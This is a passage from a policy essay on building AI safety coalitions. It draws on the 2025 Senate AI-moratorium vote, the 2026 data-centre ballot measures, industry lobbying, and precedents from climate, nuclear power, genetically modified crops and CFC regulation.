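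The victory was harder to win than the final count suggests. Shortly before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, reached a compromise with Cruz. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that one of her objections was that the original text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. The compromise cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that, according to critics, it would still have blocked rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

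The deal then collapsed. Blackburn said there were problems with the language, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. After that, few senators had a reason to defend it. Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis voted against. So the important decision was Blackburn's, and the 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators wanted strong AI laws.

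The failed compromise shows how an opponent could divide such a coalition. Its exemptions for children's safety might have satisfied some members while leaving others unprotected. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a law about catastrophic risk, only weeks earlier, and it was an obvious candidate to be called an "undue burden". AI safety groups could likewise leave their allies unprotected by agreeing to give up state laws in exchange for national testing of frontier models. Those allies would then lose the state rules on children or hiring that they had defended.

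The coalition's task was also unusually simple because its members only had to agree to delete a provision. A governor who wanted to regulate deepfakes could side with one who only objected to federal interference. To write a national law, they would have had to agree on what it should contain.

### Children, workers and believers

AI safety groups have nevertheless looked for partners on positive demands. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, then called Encode Justice, published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address present harms and future threats. The Pro-Human AI Declaration later brought PauseAI together with unions and a Christian group.

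Unlike AI safety groups, such partners have members in most congressional districts. They can also keep a campaign from looking partisan. When Cruz withdrew his compromise, PBS reports, he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", but left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who agreed with them. Opponents usually describe a coalition by the members their own voters like least, which is harder to do when a Southern Republican is sponsoring the amendment.

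Companies can weaken these alliances by satisfying the partners one at a time. A chatbot developer could win over many parents with strict limits for children, and a film studio could promise actors control over digital copies of their faces. Neither concession would slow the development of more capable models. An AI safety group that had helped a union for two years might find the union content with its contract and uninterested in testing models for biological weapons risks. The union would have done nothing wrong, since it never promised to support such testing.

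### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have recently had the most success with voters. On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Measures mostly reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results are weak evidence of national opinion.

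In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. Losing control of AI was not their main worry. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds pollution to these concerns and describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had carried on for years. Their case is close to that of the environmental justice groups in the dispute over carbon markets, and closer to that of AI-ethics critics than to PauseAI's.

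Public money was also an issue in Texas. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end data centres' sales tax exemption, which may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials saying they lacked money for schools while giving billions to data centres.

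AI safety groups that want a slowdown have an interest in this movement against data centers, since frontier companies need enormous amounts of computing power. Humans in Control and Food & Water Watch were already partners in the October walkout. But a developer that one town refuses can go to another county, as PG&E did after Bodega Bay, or abroad, where American inspectors would find it harder to check what a company was training. A local ban also applies equally to data centers that run ordinary office software and those that train frontier models.

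The two groups would split fastest if developers gave in. A company that paid for its own power plant, recycled its water and gave up its tax exemption would meet most local objections. AI safety groups would still consider it just as dangerous, and it might have more electricity than before. The campaign could also become partisan. Data centres were prominent in Democratic platforms in Texas, and Republicans who share voters' anger may hesitate to join if Democrats have claimed the issue.

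### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on the reasons

People who disagree this much can still pass a law together. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how participants in legal disputes who can't agree on a principle move to something more specific, settling the case by agreeing on the result and a narrow explanation for it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed the same approach for AI. They think it suits urgent problems and disagreements that nobody will resolve soon. Their examples include limits on military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation and greater caution in publishing risky research. People worried about fraud and people worried about superintelligence could both support greater caution in publishing. If the two sides quarrel in public instead, officials may come to treat both as interest groups competing for attention.

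Stix and Maas's historical evidence is suggestive but thin. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and biologists set common standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers missed an opportunity to shape policy when they quarrelled in public in 2003. The successes involved fairly small groups of experts who could meet and settle on a text, which is harder for a coalition of unions, churches and AI researchers.

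Deogin (2023) argued for a more ambitious alliance in *We are fighting a shared battle*, a forum post from the week before the pause letter. Deogin thinks both sides face the same underlying problem, the unaccountable power of a few AI companies, so both should want to slow or stop those companies' research. Nuclear energy is one of Deogin's examples of a technology that coalitions have constrained, but it is an awkward one because coal so often replaced reactors. The proposal also requires more agreement than Sunstein's method, because members have to share a diagnosis. Anyone who trusts Anthropic more than its rivals, or fears a hostile government more than any company, would have trouble joining.

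Stix and Maas identify three weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break when circumstances change, because its members never worked out how far it extended. It may end a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. It may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything. The 2016 plan to close Diablo Canyon was specific enough, but it broke once blackouts gave California a reason to keep the plant open.

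Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has described a more deceptive kind of alliance. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, he recalled about thirty conversations in which he asked people what they meant by consciousness. He heard some seventeen answers, and most people were surprised to learn of the others. They could all agree that consciousness was valuable because each meant something different by it. Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows because its members use its central word in different senses, and they have a reason not to clarify the word because doing so would split them. *Conflationary Alliances* suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way.

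Critch's evidence is informal, but the danger is easy to see in AI policy. A safe model might be one that won't help to build a weapon, one that doesn't reject loan applicants because of their race, or one that won't flirt with a child. Groups with these three definitions could campaign together for an AI safety agency, but they would disagree once it had to decide what to inspect. Unlike the parties to an incompletely theorised agreement, who agree on what to do but not necessarily why, the members of a conflationary alliance have no clear agreement even on what to do.

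Stix and Maas hoped in 2021 that people with different fears about AI could agree on caution about releasing research, but by 2026 the dispute over open-weight models had made agreement much harder. A safeguard against one harm can also worsen another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups.

Independent audits are a better candidate for a shared demand. The pause letter called for them, and so do many AI-ethics critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found public oversight, a theme that includes auditing, in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the two fields, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that did. They also found it in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confronted AI safety directly, so even some hostile authors want outsiders to check what companies do.

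The allies would still have to specify what auditors test. If the bill required only "safety" testing, whoever appointed the auditors would decide what that covered, and the side whose concerns were left out would feel cheated. Naming both discrimination and biological weapons would be more honest, but it would give more companies a reason to oppose the bill.

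## Where the comparison fails

The August 2026 essay *Notes from the other existential risk* offers AI safety advocates five lessons from the climate movement. Its writer, who had spent most of a career getting people and businesses to care about climate change, also lists differences between the two problems, some of which undermine the lessons.

### Five lessons from climate work

Climate advocates spent years debating a warming limit of 1.5°C. Many people came to see it as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, advocates had to explain that they hadn't lost. The writer sees a similar risk in arguments over when companies will build artificial general intelligence (usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work). The writer would rather look for precautions that make sense under any forecast.

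Advocates also treated adapting to a warmer climate as surrender. Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. AI safety groups could make the same mistake if they work only on preventing dangerous AI and neglect ways to help society withstand it.

Many advocates had also dismissed China as an obstacle, but it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. The writer thinks American AI companies may find talk of a race with China convenient because it gives them a reason to resist rules at home.

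Another mistake was relying on facts and fear to persuade people. In an Anthropic survey, 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 27% worried about AI escaping control, the least common concern. The history of nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since fear of accidents helped its opponents a lot.

Finally, climate advocates expected too much from a crisis. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 changed little. Following the philosopher Roman Krznaric, the writer argues that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis. By that argument, the break-in at Hugging Face would not be enough to bring rapid change, because AI safety has the ideas but not yet the movement. Nuclear history supports this lesson better than climate history does. Germany, where the anti-nuclear movement was strong, closed reactors in response to the Fukushima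 accident, but France did not.

### A few companies instead of billions of emitters

AI may be easier to control than climate change. Billions of people cause emissions, but only a handful of companies and a dozen or two countries matter in frontier AI. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, published soon after the 2023 pause letter, adds that stopping climate change means spending trillions of dollars to rebuild much of the world's machinery, while AI safety measures would cost very little by comparison.

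A carbon price affects everyone who buys petrol, so campaigners for Waxman-Markey needed the consent of voters and coal-state senators. A rule for frontier AI companies would bind a few firms, and most voters might never notice it, so a much narrower coalition could be enough to pass it. This difference weakens the lessons of Waxman-Markey more than those of Diablo Canyon, because only a limited number of utilities ever built reactors.

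The advantage may not last. The same writer, arguing for adaptation, quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who say prevention becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI. Open-weight models already let people outside the frontier companies build on their work.

Second Thoughts also observes that many people who build AI acknowledge its dangers, whereas for a long time few people in the fossil-fuel industry acknowledged climate change. This makes the climate movement's general distrust of industry a less reliable guide for AI safety coalitions. But this difference doesn't answer Dave Karpf's objection that commercial pressure will eventually outweigh sincerity.

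### Years instead of decades

Dario Amodei went from calling a substantial AI slowdown untenable to proposing one within eight months in 2026, much faster than the Sierra Club, which took eight years to go from accepting a reactor at Diablo Canyon to opposing new reactors in general.

Any advice that requires patience is therefore doubtful. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth had years to settle their quarrel and become allies, and Theda Skocpol wanted climate campaigners to spend years organising outside Washington. AI safety groups may not have that long. Second Thoughts advised them to play a "long game", on the assumption that the really serious risks lay in the middle and long run, but the break-in at Hugging Face came about three years later.

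Precedents can also go out of date. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The early works often focus on the 1940s, when scientists were first grappling with the bomb, while later ones focus more often on treaties and regulators. Hatz suspects that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can study it.

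### Consensus and measurement

Climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers. *Notes from the other existential risk* says AI safety advocates are still building theirs and may run out of time. But the consensus did less for climate laws than this comparison suggests. The Senate never passed a bill to create a carbon market, and Republican voters lost interest in the environment as the science got firmer. The essay itself says that telling people 97% of scientists agreed did not persuade them. Opponents of nuclear power also often won without the support of government and industry experts.

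A more important difference is measurement. Second Thoughts points out that scientists can measure global warming objectively but cannot do the same for AI's capabilities, and especially not for its risks. Carbon markets depend on measurement. EDF could insist on a hard cap for acid rain because everyone agreed on what a ton of sulphur dioxide was, but nobody has an equivalent unit for dangerous progress in AI. Amodei's "speed limit" would have to apply to a stand-in such as computing power, and companies keep learning to do more with the same amount. Carbon markets are therefore a poor template for AI laws, even if they show how negotiating with companies can divide a movement.

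### The benefits of AI

The climate writer remarks that people expect benefits from AI on the scale of curing cancer, which nobody claimed fossil fuels would do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility that AI could multiply economic output many times over, and finds few if any precedents for regulating a technology that could raise output even tenfold. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but finds no strong reason to expect a delay of several decades.

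Nuclear power offered much less than advanced AI is expected to. AI Impacts estimates that the United States forgoes tens of billions of dollars a year by making reactors so expensive, a small amount for an economy of its size. Coal and gas plants supplied electricity instead, so few customers noticed. The decisions of several countries to give up nuclear power are therefore only weak evidence that any country would give up advanced AI. If the optimists are right about AI's benefits, restricting it by mistake would also sacrifice far more than restricting reactors did.

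### Military competition

Governments can at least partly separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons, for example by controlling enrichment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Germany could close its reactors without giving another country a military advantage, but a government that slows AI may fear that it is giving one away. The success of national campaigns against reactors is therefore a poor guide to whether a national campaign against AI could succeed.

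The history of nuclear weapons is more relevant here, and it is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear work. According to research reviewed by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei faces a similar problem, since he wants an agreement with China but also wants the United States to stop selling it powerful chips.

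Military considerations don't always decide the outcome. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968, partly because public opposition threatened to split the governing party. But Swedish leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and few governments have similar doubts about AI.

### Money

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups allied with the industry before the 2026 midterm elections (Campaign Legal Center, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, 2026). Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent another $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of the year (Issue One, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI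 labs talk antitrust*, 2026). American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The technology companies' first-quarter lobbying was roughly three times that rate, without adjusting for inflation, though it was not only about AI.

This money achieved little in the elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.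 Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost his primary after Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. But the Anthropic-backed Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's wealth is therefore not yet a good reason to expect campaigners to lose elections. It may matter more when Congress writes the details of a law, which few voters follow. Corporate lobbying appears to have noticeably reduced Waxman-Markey's chances of becoming law. AI money also differs from nuclear money because some of it supports regulation. No utility paid for the campaign against Diablo Canyon. The closest environmental precedent is the gas money that the Sierra Club took for its campaign against coal, but gas companies were paying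 to restrict a rival, whereas Anthropic would have to obey the laws it supports.

### A model or a warning

The anti-nuclear campaign largely succeeded for people who wanted reactors stopped. The Clamshell Alliance's first protest against the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, in 1976, led to 18 arrests. A protest the following spring led to more than 1,400, and about 18,000 people attended a rally in 1978. Arnie Alpert, who worked in the alliance's office, recalls in Waging Nonviolence's *45 years after Three Mile Island, we need a ‘No Nukes’ comeback* (2024) that after the Three Mile Island accident, everyone from financiers to ordinary voters understood that the promise of safe, clean and affordable nuclear power was a fraud. One of Seabrook's two planned reactors opened in 1990, but by then American utilities had stopped ordering new ones.

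AI Impacts considers the restraint very costly but still takes encouragement from it. It concludes that technological development is not inevitable, and that small groups can block individual projects and then build national movements. Italy, for example, shut its four nuclear plants by 1990, after a referendum prompted by Chernobyl. When a later government planned new reactors, 94% of voters rejected them in 2011.

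Others see the same history as a warning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says Germany's closures increased its dependence on Russian fossil fuels, and that a shortage of nuclear power is now holding back AI. *The axis of US decline* groups together opponents of reactors, AI and data centres, and considers what America would be like if it had built the thousand nuclear plants its Atomic Energy Commission once planned for 2000.

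The two readings rest on different views of whether nuclear power should have been restrained. People who think reactors were too dangerous or too expensive see a movement that protected the public from a powerful industry, while people who think reactors would have replaced coal see one that caused deaths and emissions despite good intentions. Whether AI should be slowed is a separate question that depends on the dangers of AI. Someone could consistently think the campaign against reactors was a mistake and still copy its methods against a technology they consider worse.

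A person can also consistently oppose both technologies. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power and that officials are using a supposed race with China to discard safety limits. In a report published by the institute, Guerra and Khlaaf warn that this could lead regulators to accept more public exposure to radiation.

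The evidence that campaigners did much to stop nuclear power is weak for American reactors, and their share of the responsibility could be as low as a few per cent. If it is that low, the campaign is not much of a model or a warning for AI safety coalitions. People who see it as either one usually assume that it had a large effect.

One part of the warning should concern even those who approve of the campaign. The Sierra Club's 1974 policy against new reactors was conditional, yet it is still in force. Supporters can say that the problems of safety, waste and weapons remain, but the club gave no one outside it the job of deciding when the conditions had been met. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence is also conditional, to be lifted only with scientific agreement and public support. Unless the law said how to judge when those conditions had been met, a ban meant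 to be temporary could last indefinitely.

Nuclear restraint may not last either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a possible revival of nuclear power as technology companies look for electricity to run AI, though it notes that delays and cost overruns have repeatedly ended earlier hopes for one. Alpert thinks the public has slowly forgotten what it learned in 1979, and former Clamshell members are meeting again to remind people.

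### One movement in one country

Most of this history concerns one movement in the United States, and people study it because they know how it ended. Historians write less about campaigns that failed immediately. A technology that a country abandoned can also look doomed in hindsight, which makes its opponents seem less important than they were. Hatz reports similar concerns among researchers who use nuclear precedents: they may be relying on a single case, the historical record may be biased, and history does not show what would have happened otherwise.

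Hatz still defends the comparison with AI, because a precedent can be useful without being a close match. People can borrow concepts from it, use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and learn from policies that failed. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. But the works in the review are mostly about weapons, treaties and regulators, so they offer little direct support for conclusions about how campaigners should choose allies.

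According to AI Impacts, France announced its large nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate, which may help explain why protesters achieved so little there. Campaigners' success may depend less on their tactics than on whether their country gives them a chance to vote, sue or join a government.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops offer a better test, because the technology succeeded in the United States and largely failed in Europe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Environmental groups, farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations campaigned against the crops, and British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients in 1998. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in 1999 five countries refused to approve any more. By 2018 European farmers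 grew about 100,000 hectares of modified crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The campaign against genetically modified crops in Europe supports some of the lessons from nuclear power. Campaigners focused on one company, the seed producer Monsanto, and still built a broad coalition. Monsanto failed to defeat them, although it spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign. National governments could also set their own rules, so campaigners could win in one country and use that victory to influence others. This is a reason for AI safety groups to defend state laws against federal preemption, although a state would find it much harder to keep out an AI model than a crop.

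Other lessons from the nuclear split fit the campaign against genetically modified crops less well. Protesters who destroyed fields of these crops kept their ties with mainstream groups, so radical tactics need not split a movement. The campaign also didn't need a disaster caused by the technology, since public concern grew after an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved modified crops.

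European shoppers, however, gave up little by rejecting genetically modified food, which was at best slightly cheaper. People who use AI every day would miss it. A limit on training future models could let them keep the models they have, but it would deny them improvements they have come to expect. Many scientists consider the crops safe, so the campaign against them can also be read as either a model or a warning.

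### CFCs

Far fewer people regret the restrictions on CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Groups such as NRDC publicised the danger, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production.

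Friends of the Earth also put pressure on companies by organising a boycott, and Britain's aerosol industry dropped its opposition to regulation before governments strengthened the treaty in 1990. But profit may have mattered as much as protest. The chemical company DuPont had realised that it could make more money from substitutes if every country restricted CFCs. Even if it had acted alone, the United States would have gained benefits estimated at about $3.5 trillion, largely from preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion.

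AI has neither advantage so far. Second Thoughts expresses doubt that safe AI will ever be more profitable than unsafe AI, so companies have less reason to change sides than DuPont had. A country that slowed its own developers would still be exposed to models built elsewhere. Restraint was also easier with CFCs, modified crops and reactors because people had substitutes, although the substitute for reactors was sometimes coal, whereas the closest substitute for one company's frontier model is usually another company's.
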